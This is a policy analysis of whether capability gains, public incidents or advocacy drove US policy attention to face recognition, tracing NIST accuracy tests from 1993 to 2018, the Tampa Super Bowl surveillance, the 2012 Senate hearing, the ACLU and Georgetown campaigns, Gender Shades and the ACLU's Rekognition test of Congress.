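# What drives policy attention to AI harms: capability gains, public incidents or advocacy? Evidence from face recognition and frontier AI

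## Policy attention and the three things that might drive it

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Visa offices use it to catch people applying under a second name, police use it to identify suspects from pictures, and phone owners use it to unlock their screens. It is a good case for studying how governments respond to artificial intelligence because improvements in the technology and government responses to it can both be dated. A US government agency has measured the software's accuracy since 1993, and city councils, state legislatures and Congress keep records of their hearings, bills and votes.

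In November 2018 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2018) announced that face recognition software had become about 20 times better in four years at searching a database for a matching photograph. Six months later San Francisco became the first US city to forbid its own departments to use face recognition, and Somerville, Massachusetts, soon followed. Neither city gave the improvement as a reason. The findings that open the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) cite civil rights, racial injustice and "continuous government monitoring". The preamble to the Somerville City Council's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019) likens face surveillance in public places to making everyone carry and display a photo card at all times. The councillors did mention accuracy, but to object that the software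 did far worse on women, young people and people of colour.

Both can be true, since average errors can fall sharply while a gap between groups remains. But if the software's progress did not move these councils, what did?

### What each explanation predicts

Governments may act on AI harms because systems have become more capable, because something went wrong in public, or because organised advocates pressed them to. These explanations have to account for policy attention, meaning the observable time and effort that public bodies give a problem, and then for enactment, meaning the adoption of a binding rule.

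Each answer implies something about when policy should move, where, with what justification and in which direction.

| Driver | Timing | Place | Stated reasons | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Soon after a published gain | Wherever the software is on sale, so almost everywhere at once | New powers, or fewer errors | Tighter if the gain makes mass surveillance practical, looser if it removes an objection |
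| Public incident | Weeks to a couple of years after a specific harm | Where the harm happened, then places that feel exposed to the same thing | The case itself, by name | Usually tighter, but looser after a crime that the software helped to solve |
| Advocacy | When a campaign is ready, with or without fresh news | Where campaigners have members and friendly legislators | The campaigners' own arguments | Whichever way the better organised side wants |

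Comparing places helps most in telling the three possible drivers apart. Any American city could buy the same software in 2019, so a jump in accuracy cannot by itself explain why San Francisco acted and thousands of other cities did not, though it could explain why no city had acted ten years earlier. Local politics also plays a part, and it does not fit neatly into any row of the table. Aaron Peskin, the San Francisco supervisor who sponsored the ban, said the city had an "outsize responsibility" to regulate technology companies because they had their headquarters there, according to the trade publication SourceSecurity.

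The reasons stated in laws are usually trusted too much. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, wrote part of the San Francisco ordinance and helped to write Somerville's, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. A preamble that campaigners helped to draft is good evidence of which arguments they expected to win the vote, but much weaker evidence of what started the process. A preamble that doesn't mention capability gains is also weak evidence that they played no part, because campaigners may have taken up the issue just when the software started to work.

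Incidents are also harder to pin down than they look. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traced the vote to a review of city policy that began in 2014 with the case of Denise Green, whom police had falsely arrested. Her case contributed to the law, but it involved an error by a licence-plate reader, and the ban came five years after the review began. Somerville had even less of an incident to point to, and the digital-rights group EFF praised its council for acting ahead of the harm.

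### Streams, windows and bursts

Political scientists have studied what drives policy attention for forty years. The most widely used framework comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington and published the results in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, restate it as three streams that flow more or less independently. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. In the policy stream, experts and interest groups develop proposals, often long before there is demand for them. The politics stream contains elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period when the politics are favourable and someone can connect a recognised problem to a ready proposal. Kingdon called the people who invest their time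 in making that connection policy entrepreneurs.

In Kingdon's account, a window can open in the problem stream when an indicator changes, such as the unemployment rate or the crime rate, or when a sudden event draws wide attention. A capability milestone, a dated and measured improvement in what an AI system can do, is an unusual indicator because a falling error rate looks like good news, while rising unemployment looks like trouble to anyone who reads the figure. Before the milestone can count as a problem, someone, usually an advocate, has to argue that software that works is more dangerous than software that doesn't.

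Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters affect the policy agenda, reserves the term "focusing event" for something sudden, unexpected and harmful that happens at a particular time and place (*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, 2019). Such events reliably raise attention but do not reliably change policy. Birkland's own cases show several problems with the simple account in which an event leads to policy change.

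Birkland cites earlier work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials promoting nuclear power in the United States had collapsed by 1974. That was five years before the Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania, which many people believe killed the American nuclear industry. Congress responded quickly to the attacks of September 11, 2001 with the USA Patriot Act, most of whose provisions had already been on conservative wish lists for years. After the 1999 school shooting at Columbine, commentators blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress legislated on harsher penalties and school security money, which were among the few responses it had both the power and the votes to pass.

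Birkland calls the theory retrodictive because nobody can say how "focal" an event was until its effects have appeared, and he looks for them over roughly two years. This invites a circular argument, since a researcher who lists only the incidents that led to laws will always confirm the incident explanation. A fair test also needs incidents that did not lead to laws and laws that followed no incident.

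The third piece is Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium. Most policy changes very little from year to year, because governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at once and leave the rest to small communities of specialists. When one interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call it a policy monopoly in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. A policy monopoly depends on a favourable public image of what it controls. The public associated civilian nuclear power with progress and expertise until its opponents associated it with danger. When the image turns unfavourable, new participants get involved, the issue moves to Congress or the president, and a policy area that had hardly changed in decades may change within a couple of years.

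Their example is crime. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all peaked together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The researchers decline to say whether press coverage, public concern or hearings drove the other two, because each fed the rest. Based on their theory, they expect some burst to be under way somewhere almost all the time, but they cannot use it to predict which issue comes next.

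That limits how well anyone can forecast AI law. It also suggests caution about attributing a burst of policy attention to one cause, since a burst may follow a single huge shock or a buildup of small ones.

### Why the explanations can combine

Capability gains, incidents and advocacy may equally be steps in one causal process, rather than the rival explanations they have appeared to be so far. As software improves, police departments and shops buy and use it. Wider use leads to mistakes and abuses that could not have happened before. Most go unnoticed, but in some cases the victim is publicly named, gets a lawyer and draws press coverage. Campaigners who have already drafted a bill then take these cases to a legislature.

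If this is how things go, asking which driver matters "most" is slightly confused, and it is better to ask what determined the timing and what would have happened if one link had been missing. A capability that is never deployed harms nobody outside a laboratory, and incidents tend to fade when there are no organised groups to respond to them. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this literature and reports Birkland's earlier finding that an event's effect depends on whether the public already cares, how clear the causes are, and whether groups are ready to mobilise. Advocacy can evidently succeed without a recent local incident, as it did in Somerville. It is unlikely to succeed without some underlying capability, because few people would campaign against software that never worked.

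The chain is hard to test because years pass between a capability gain and any law that eventually results from it, and much else happens in that time. A long gap between milestone and statute is therefore weak evidence that the capability gain did not drive the law, though a short gap would be decent evidence that it did.

Advocacy here includes people who want fewer rules. Better software leads to successes as well as failures, and police forces and vendors can organise around the successes. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) mentions a murder case from June 2018, a shooting at a newspaper. Investigators identified the suspect with face recognition, and the technique made national news. Signé, summarising other researchers, describes large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" who work on problem definition, solutions and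 politics all at once.

### Counting attention, and counting law separately

Researchers usually measure policy attention by counting hearings held, bills introduced, witnesses called, and mentions of a term in official proceedings. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* found that mentions of AI in the Congressional Record more than tripled between the 115th Congress (2017 and 2018) and the 116th (2019 and 2020). Counting mentions is quick and easy to repeat, but it is crude, because a speech about competing with China counts the same as a speech about a wrongful arrest.

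Each measure of policy attention has some weakness. A single member of Congress can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing, and can introduce it again two years later. Hearings are probably better evidence of priorities, because a committee chair must give up scarce time to hold them. None of these measures shows what policymakers want to do, so ten hearings on how to speed up police use of face recognition count the same as ten on how to stop it.

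Counting laws alone would be a poor way to measure policy attention, because laws follow public priorities less closely than hearings or bills do. In the second of the 2006 essays, Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson compared decades of answers to a Gallup poll question about the most important problem facing the country with what Washington did on each topic. Averaged over the topics, the correlation with public priorities was 0.32 for hearings and 0.30 for bills, but only 0.13 for statutes, where 1 means that two series move in step and 0 means that they are unrelated. They attribute this to institutional friction. A hearing needs a willing committee, while a statute needs both chambers and normally the president, and each step gives opponents a chance to stop it. The totals in their data fit this explanation, with about 379,000 bills and 17,044 statutes from roughly the same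 half-century, or some 22 bills for every law.

In their results, the correlation between public concern and hearings on science and technology was 0.00, and the correlation with statutes was slightly negative. This may be partly because so few people ever name science as the nation's biggest problem that there is little to track. Even so, a wave of hearings on a technology such as AI is poor evidence that voters are worried about it.

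Later theorists have extended Kingdon's scheme to account for the gap between attention and law. Signé describes a version with two windows. In the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together. In the decision window, the proposal has to survive vetoes, bargaining and the balance of power between parties. An issue can pass through the agenda window and fail in the decision window, as has happened with many AI bills in Congress.

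Counting laws also requires care. Somerville had about 81,000 residents when it banned face recognition, and its ban cannot bind state or federal police, but a simple tally counts it the same as a statewide law. A repeal is also an enactment, so the tally would count it alongside new restrictions. A sound record therefore includes who adopted each rule, whom it binds, and whether it loosened or tightened the existing rules.

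### The error rates

The face recognition record also needs a few technical terms, because the word "accuracy" covers two different errors in two different tasks.

One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which compares the face in front of the phone with the owner's. One-to-many matching searches a database for the person in a single photograph, as a detective might do with a picture from a crime scene.

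In both tasks the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a match. The miss rate is how often the system fails to find the right person when that person is there to find. The false match rate is how often the system accepts the wrong person. For a database search, that means the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Better software reduces both errors, but with any given version the operator has to trade one against the other.

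Searching a database for a face is much harder than checking whether two faces match, because every extra face in the database is another chance to be wrong. Suppose a system wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a million, which would be excellent for unlocking a phone. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match in a database of N strangers would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, which is about 10% for 100,000 people and about 63% for a million. With a million people, most searches for someone who isn't in the database would therefore match an innocent person.

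Figures from Grother and colleagues, who ran one of Microsoft's algorithms against a database of 12 million people using police mugshots, show the trade-off in a real system. This is how they would apply to a hypothetical 2,000 searches, half for people who are in the database and half for people who are not.

With no threshold, the software returns the most similar faces and leaves the judgement to a human reviewer. Among the 1,000 people who are in the database, it fails to put the right face first for four or five. It also returns a list of faces for each of the 1,000 people who are absent, and all of those faces are wrong. If the operator sets the threshold so strictly that only one of the 1,000 absent people triggers a match, the misses rise from four or five to 158. A rival algorithm from another developer, SIAT, missed only 107 at that setting, so which software is best depends on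 where the operator sets the threshold.

These results are also for mugshots, taken face-on in decent light. Pictures from a webcam or a street camera are harder to match, and Grother and colleagues warn that the human reviewers also make mistakes.

The two errors hurt different people. A miss means that police fail to find someone they are looking for. A false match can put a stranger under suspicion, and is the kind of error that produces a public incident. The 20-fold gain that NIST announced in 2018 was a fall in misses in searches with no threshold. Even with that improvement, these searches still give the reviewer a list of faces when the person in the photograph is not in the database.

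## Face recognition accuracy from 1993 to 2018, and how little law followed

The US government began testing face recognition in September 1993 through the FERET programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. NIST ran the later rounds as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). From 2006, developers submitted their software to NIST, which ran it on its own servers with photographs the developers had never seen and published the scores.

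The table's miss rates for 1993, 1997 and 2002 come from Jackson (2007), *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*. The 2006 figures come from Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, and the later ones come from NIST and from Grother and colleagues.

| Year of test | Task | Photographs | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
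| 1993 | One-to-one | Studio portraits taken on different days | 79% |
| 1997 | One-to-one | The same portraits | 54% |
| 2002 | One-to-one | Visa photographs | 20% |
| 2006 | One-to-one | The same visa photographs | 2.6% |
| 2006 | One-to-one | New high-resolution studio photographs | about 1% |
| 2010 | One-to-many | Mostly police mugshots | about 5% |
| 2013–14 | One-to-many, 1.6 million people | Mostly police mugshots | 4.1% |
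| 2018 | One-to-many, 1.6 million people | The same set as in 2013–14 | 0.23% |

In the one-to-one rows, the software wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000. The one-to-many rows have no threshold, and a miss means the right person was not first in the list.

### Why the two series do not join up

In the table's eight rows, the miss rate rises from 1% to 5% after 2006 because NIST moved to searching a database, not because the software got worse. Searching a database is harder because a false match rate of one in 1,000 would bring up about 1,600 strangers in a search of 1.6 million people.

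Grother and colleagues also ran searches at a strict threshold, which allowed one false alarm per 1,000 searches for people not in the database. These are no more comparable to the one-to-one tests than the searches without a threshold, because the software could wrongly accept only about one pair of strangers in 1.6 billion if the comparisons were independent. At this threshold, the best miss rate fell from 9.7% in 2013 to 1.6% in 2018, a sixfold gain, compared with roughly twentyfold without a threshold. Accuracy therefore improved much less for cameras that must raise an alarm by themselves than the well-known twentyfold figure suggests.

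The one-to-one rows are not entirely uniform either. The 1993 figure comes from a later re-run of an early algorithm that needed a person to mark the eyes in each picture, while the 1997 software found the face without help. Phillips and colleagues argue that the 2002 visa photographs were about as hard to match as the old portraits. Their evidence is that one simple, dated algorithm missed 87% of the true matches among the portraits and 80% among the visa photographs.

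### How much of the 2006 gain was better photographs

The new photographs of 2006 were much easier to match than the visa photographs. The same dated algorithm missed 39% of the true matches in the new set, about half its failure rate on the visa set. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame had taken the new photographs with a six-megapixel camera, with about 400 pixels between the eyes. The visa photographs had 75, and heavy compression had shrunk each file to about 10,000 bytes. Photographs of the same person were taken at most eight months apart at Notre Dame, but up to three years apart in the visa set.

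NIST could separate the effect of better software from that of better pictures because it had kept the 2002 visa photographs and ran the 2006 software on them. The best algorithm, from Toshiba, missed 2.6% of matches, compared with 20% for the 2002 algorithms, so better software reduced misses by a factor of 7.7. The total improvement was at least a factor of 20, so better pictures account for a factor of at least about 2.6 (20 ÷ 7.7).

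Even a 7.7-fold gain is a bit generous, because Toshiba had designed its algorithm for small images like those in passports, and it did not do consistently well on the other sets. Four other strong algorithms missed about 5% of the visa matches, a fourfold gain. The best miss rate on the Notre Dame set rose from 0.8% to 11% when one of the two photographs was taken in a hallway or outdoors.

The government had also asked for this improvement. Before the 2006 test, NIST's Face Recognition Grand Challenge set developers the goal of cutting misses tenfold, to 2%, and gave them a large set of practice images. Four algorithms met the goal. Phillips and colleagues credit the government's tests and challenge problems as a key factor in the fall in errors since 1993, and the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI were among the bodies that supported the work. Some of the capability gains were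 therefore a result of policy, which complicates any claim that technology moved first and government reacted.

### Why neural networks produced the second jump

Progress then slowed. Between 2010 and 2013 the leading developer, the Japanese company NEC, cut its misses in database searches by about 30%, and the other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. Misses fell twentyfold over the next five years, when the industry replaced its old methods with convolutional neural networks.

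The older methods measured a face in ways that engineers had largely chosen in advance. For instance, the simple algorithm that Phillips and colleagues used as a yardstick represents each face as a blend of standard patterns and compares the blends. A shadow across the cheek can change the blend as much as a different person would. A convolutional network instead passes the image through many layers of small filters. A computer tunes those filters on labelled photographs until pictures of the same person give similar results and pictures of different people give different ones. Because the training pictures show the same people smiling, turning away and standing in bad light, the tuning favours filters that ignore those differences.

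According to Grother and colleagues, the training data also came to cover more people, from many pictures of roughly 10,000 people for the first networks to roughly 10 million people for later ones. They attribute the accuracy gains since 2013 largely to better tolerance of poor images. A few side-on pictures had stayed in their mugshot set by accident, and Microsoft's algorithm very often recognised those too.

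By 2018 at least 28 developers had software that beat the best of 2013, while others had miss rates above 50% in some tests. Even the leading algorithms missed more matches when more time had passed between photographs. Microsoft's miss rate rose from 0.32% for photographs taken two years apart to 1.6% for those taken 18 years apart. None of the five algorithms that NIST tested on twins could tell identical twins apart.

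### Two results that might have triggered a rule

A capability threshold is a level of performance, set in advance, at which a rule or safeguard applies. Nobody had set one for face recognition. The Grand Challenge set its 2% target in advance, but no rule or safeguard applied when developers reached it. In hindsight, two published results could have served as thresholds.

On 29 March 2007, NIST released its report on the 2006 test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006 and Iris Challenge Evaluation 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Bowyer and colleagues, 2007), which was the first to compare people with the software. Twenty-six undergraduates at the University of Texas at Dallas looked at 80 pairs of faces for two seconds each and rated how sure they were that both pictures showed the same person. In every pair, one photograph had controlled lighting and the other did not. The researchers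 chose pairs that about half the algorithms had got right, which if anything put the software at a disadvantage.

According to the summary of the journal version, the best algorithms were more accurate than people on unfamiliar faces. In the detailed results, one algorithm, from Tsinghua University, beat the students, and two others did about as well. Six of the seven matched or beat the students when the software could wrongly accept 5% of strangers, fifty times the rate in the table. Later in the paper, Phillips and colleagues call people and algorithms "comparable". The people tested were students, not trained examiners. A law that took effect "when software outperforms humans" would have led to disputes over which humans and which false-accept rate to use.

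The trade press read the result as good news for buyers. Government Executive's *Picture This* quoted Jeremy Grant, an identity-industry analyst, who dismissed the 2002 error rate as "a carnival trick, not a security solution". Grant thought the new results made face recognition a legitimate security tool, though still a stretch for cameras that scan crowds. The article also described the 20% error rate of 2002 as innocent people falsely identified as security risks, when it was the share of true matches that the software missed. A civil liberties campaigner who relied on the article would have had the wrong figure for false identifications.

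The second candidate is the 2018 report by Grother and colleagues, who wrote that face recognition had undergone "an industrial revolution". But their advice was for customers, who should find out whether their installed software predates the new algorithms and ask their supplier for the latest version. Grother told Route Fifty that organisations should think about a "technology refresh cycle". NIST's job was to measure the software, and nobody had the job of deciding what should follow from a twentyfold gain.

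### Tampa, January 2001

The first episode in the United States to resemble a public incident came when the software was still inaccurate. On 28 January 2001, cameras at Raymond James Stadium in Tampa, Florida, photographed people arriving for the Super Bowl, and software compared their faces with pictures of wanted people, without the spectators' knowledge. Security Sales & Integration's *Viisage Face-Recognition Technology Used at Sporting Events* (2001) identified the supplier as Viisage, a Massachusetts company, whose system ran for eight days at the stadium and in the Ybor City district. Its makers had lent the system to the police.

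The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported 19 matches in a crowd of 100,000, none of them involving a serious criminal, and attributed this more to unreliable equipment than to a law-abiding crowd. IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the cameras had identified no criminals at all.

Advocates reacted within days. In a letter of 1 February to Tampa's mayor and city council chairman, the ACLU called for public hearings and raised the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches (ACLU, 2001). When the police moved the technology to the city's streets, the ACLU complained in a longer report that they were now using a tool for finding terrorists to look for petty criminals and runaways. It said it had no evidence that the Tampa police had misused the system.

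Despite an event on a known date, national coverage and an organised group with a demand, the police were still free to use the technology. IAPP noted that the street system had not worked either. By 2010, however, Tampa police were photographing people at traffic stops and checking the photos against 7.5 million mugshots, and had made more than 500 arrests that way.

One explanation for why so little came of the episode is that it had no victim. Nobody went to jail because of a false match, and the ACLU's case rested on what the system might become. The technology's failure probably weakened that case too, since a council has little reason to ban something that does not work. This fits the idea that advocacy needs some underlying capability to oppose, but the evidence comes from one city, and other explanations would fit as well. For example, the September 11 attacks, less than eight months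 after the game, made objections to surveillance much harder to press.

### After September 11, law that asked for more

The attacks did quickly produce law on biometrics, the identification of people by their bodies. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress ordered a technology standard for confirming identity. NIST described its task under the act as developing and certifying a "highly accurate" standard that included biometric identifiers. Companies noticed, and in August 2002 Route Fifty's *NIST identifies good and bad points of biometrics* (2002) carried a prediction that homeland defence would be the market for the next two or three years and that firms unable to get into it would go out of business.

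The FRVT of 2002 was part of this response. NIST ran it with 13 other US agencies and with Canadian and British partners to prepare a report it owed Congress that November. Ten companies took part, and NIST announced that performance was only about half as good on outdoor photographs as on indoor ones. This sequence runs against the simple capability explanation, because a disaster led to a law that led to the test, and the results went back to Congress as advice on what to buy.

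The advice on visa biometrics is the clearest case before 2016 of an official action based on an accuracy result. NIST, together with the Justice and State Departments, used its tests to recommend checking visa applicants and visa holders with fingerprints and face recognition together. The advice favoured more use of face recognition and treated its weakness as a technical limit that fingerprints could make up for. In a later statement, NIST still rated fingerprint systems as more accurate in operation.

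Poor accuracy did hold the technology back, though. Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama recalled in 2012 that many people had wanted face recognition at airports after the attacks. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, had looked into it and left office with one piece of advice for his successor: "Emphasize the fingerprint." Low capability may well have kept face recognition off the legislative agenda indirectly, because legislators have nothing to restrict if officials don't buy the system.

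### Illinois, 2008

Illinois adopted its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. The act requires a company to get a person's consent before recording a biometric such as a fingerprint or the geometry of a face. Accounts of its origin usually point to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. The bankruptcy raised the question of who would get the customers' prints.

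If that account is right, the most important early American law on face recognition was prompted by an incident that had nothing to do with faces. San Francisco's ban can similarly be traced to the licence-plate reader that led police to Denise Green. In both cases legislators wrote a rule broader than the incident that prompted it. The concern with Pay By Touch was who would hold the data after a bankruptcy, however accurate the scanners were. The act applied to private companies but not to the police. By 2012 Texas also had a consent rule.

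### The Senate hearing of 2012

On 18 July 2012 Senator Al Franken of Minnesota chaired a hearing on face recognition in the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. The printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2014), shows that his reasons for holding it were mostly about who had started using the software. In 2010 Facebook had introduced Tag Suggestions, which created a "faceprint" for its users unless they switched it off. Franken thought this might be the world's largest private collection of faceprints. In February 2012 the FBI had started a pilot that let police in Michigan search 12.8 million mugshots, and Maryland and Hawaii had signed up.

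Franken worried about the FBI using face recognition at political protests. He showed slides from FBI presentations in which the technology identified people at campaign rallies, and asked whether any rule discouraged this. Jerome Pender, the FBI's witness, could not think of a rule that mentioned political events, but said the system did not permit such use. No federal law regulated police use of face recognition.

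Franken said that the technology would in time identify strangers quickly and reliably, but that "it is not there quite just yet". He took this as a reason to start, because it left a little time. He also mentioned an experiment by Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University, a witness that day. Acquisti's team had photographed students on a campus and identified about a third of them by using off-the-shelf software to match the pictures with Facebook photographs. In another experiment, the team identified about 10% of the pseudonymous members of a dating site. These demonstrations seem to have influenced the hearing more than any error rate, perhaps because a senator can picture them happening to a voter.

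Brian Martin of MorphoTrust, which supplied face recognition to federal and state agencies, told the subcommittee about the government's test results. He cited a 2010 NIST report as showing that the best algorithms were over 100 times better than a decade earlier. He said that they now recognised a matching pair 99.7% of the time, with about one false match in 1,000. Martin did not expect accuracy on good-quality images to keep improving at that pace. Within six years the miss rate in mugshot searches had fallen twentyfold, so a legislator who relied on his forecast would have underestimated the improvement.

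Advocates, including a lawyer from EFF, also took part, while the National Sheriffs' Association argued for wider use. Franken asked the FBI and Facebook to set an example voluntarily and said that Congress "may need to act", but Congress did not pass a law. In October the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, published voluntary recommendations for companies, based on a workshop it had held the previous December. One of its commissioners objected that the document went "too far, too soon" (Rosch, 2012, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*).

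### Did accuracy figures move anyone before 2016?

Accuracy gains did draw policy attention in these episodes, but they never led to a restriction. The 2002 results supported a recommendation to use face recognition at the border. At the 2012 hearing, Maneesha Mithal, testifying for the FTC, explained that high costs and limited accuracy had until recently kept companies from using the technology widely, and that better cameras and billions of online photographs had changed this. Her testimony is the best evidence from these years that better software attracts legislators' attention by becoming more widely used. No federal statute followed, so it is evidence only about attention.

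The third case is *Facial Recognition Technology* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Its explanation of why GAO did the study begins by saying that the technology "now can surpass human performance in some cases", eight years after NIST had published much the same finding. GAO reported that no federal privacy law expressly regulated commercial use of the technology. It made no new recommendations, but repeated an earlier suggestion that Congress consider strengthening consumer privacy law.

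A year later GAO examined police use of face recognition. By then the FBI's system held more than 30 million photographs, up from 12.8 million in the pilot. GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016) told the bureau to do more to ensure privacy and accuracy. Accuracy had finally become an official argument for tighter control, because GAO found that the FBI had not done enough to make sure its searches were reliable.

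## The campaign behind the first bans, 2016 to mid-2019

GAO criticised the FBI's face searches in May 2016. By the end of October, campaigners had drafted two model bills to regulate police face recognition, neither of which would have banned it.

The ACLU's campaign came first. On 21 September 2016, the group and its allies launched Community Control Over Police Surveillance to get city councils to adopt versions of one ordinance (ACLU of Florida, 2016). The headline of the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* gives the number of cities as 11, but the list underneath has 12. Under the campaign's principles, police would need a public hearing and a council vote before buying or using any surveillance tool, and the same would apply to tools they already owned. They would also publish yearly figures on how they used the tools. The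 17 partner organisations included the NAACP, a civil rights group, and the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit federal power. Santa Clara, California, had adopted an ordinance limiting police purchases of surveillance technology earlier that year, according to Truthout.

The principles did not single out face recognition. Even the April 2021 version of the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) Model Bill* includes a ban on it only as an optional addition.

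### A report that expected police to keep the technology

The other bill came from Georgetown University's law school on 18 October 2016. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016) drew on a year of research and more than 100 requests for police records. It estimated that police could run face searches on photographs of over 117 million American adults, about one in two, because at least 26 states let police search driver's licence photographs. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, ran 8,000 searches a month on the photographs of seven million drivers and did not require officers to have even a reasonable suspicion. Of the 52 agencies that had used the software, only one, in Ohio, had a policy that expressly forbade officers to track people engaged in political or religious activity. San Francisco's police did comparatively well, as one of two agencies that had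 made buying the software conditional on its accuracy.

Garvie and her co-authors called police use "inevitable" and wrote that their report "does not aim to stop it". Their model act would have required reasonable suspicion for any search and a court order for most searches of licence photographs. Police could have scanned faces on live video only in life-threatening emergencies. The ACLU's Washington state branch took a similar position that year. It worked with Seattle's police on a policy that allowed face recognition as long as the department audited it and never used it to track people in real time, according to the ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous*.

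By May 2019 Garvie was asking Congress for a moratorium on police use of face recognition, and the ACLU was helping cities write bans. Campaigners' demands had become much stricter in less than three years.

### The House hearing of March 2017

The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on police face recognition on 22 March 2017. Georgetown Law's page on *The Perpetual Line-Up* credits the report for the hearing, at which Bedoya testified, but IAPP reported that much of the two hours was spent on GAO's findings about the FBI. The background notes in the committee's *Committee to Review Law Enforcement's Policies on Facial Recognition Technology* (2017) draw on both the report and GAO's findings, so campaigners and government auditors probably share the credit for the hearing, which no incident prompted.

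The committee's chairman, Utah Republican Jason Chaffetz, was angry that the FBI had used the software for years without publishing the privacy assessment that the law required. The committee also concluded that the software misidentified women and African Americans more often. One stated purpose of the hearing was to decide whether legislation was necessary, but Congress passed none.

Georgetown's research had more effect on administrators. Georgetown Law reports that the ACLU used it to persuade Vermont to stop face searches of licence photographs, although the searches' illegality under state law presumably helped. Georgetown Law also reports that NIST added regular checks for demographic bias to its testing, as Garvie and her colleagues had recommended. If so, campaigners helped decide which accuracy figures the government published, and the influence of those figures on policy was not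 entirely independent of advocacy.

### Gender Shades, February 2018

Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft, two researchers outside government, produced the best-known statistics on bias. Their paper *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman.

They began by checking the photographs that researchers used to test such software. Using a skin-type scale from dermatology, they found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection and 86.2% of another. A product could fail on most dark-skinned women and still score well on either collection. They therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, better balanced by skin type and gender, and tested three companies' products on them.

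| Share of faces whose gender the software got wrong | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Face++, a Chinese product, did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men but failed on a third of darker-skinned women. Reporting results only by skin type or only by gender would have hidden how badly it did on that group.

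These products guessed gender, which is a different task from matching faces, so the 34.7% is not the rate at which police software picks out the wrong person. The study suggests that companies had trained and tested their products on unrepresentative faces, which could well harm matching too, but it didn't measure matching accuracy.

Much of the public debate missed this distinction. ABA Journal described the results as errors in "identifying" darker faces. At a House hearing in May 2019, Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts said that companies were selling police a technology that worked only 30% of the time, a figure that may be a garbled version of the error rate for darker-skinned women. The study influenced the campaign partly because people thought it showed more than it did.

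It also changed the products. Buolamwini told the same hearing that IBM and Microsoft had narrowed their gaps after the study, though both companies' products were still more accurate for men and for people with lighter skin. She then ran the same test on Amazon's product and found error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

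Amazon was already selling its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had started using it in 2017. On 26 July 2018 the ACLU published a test that, unlike *Gender Shades*, involved searching for a match. The group searched for every member of Congress in a collection of arrest photographs (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). According to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*, the ACLU searched for 535 members in 25,000 photographs using the software's default settings, and the test cost $12.33.

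The software matched 28 members of Congress, about 5%, to someone else's mugshot. The 28 included John Lewis, the civil rights leader from Georgia. About 40% of them were people of colour, who made up only about 20% of Congress.

The 5% failure rate corresponds to a much lower error rate per comparison. The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000), so 28 errors come to roughly one in 480,000. But police databases are much larger than 25,000. At the same rate, each search of Pinellas County's seven million drivers would bring up about 15 strangers.

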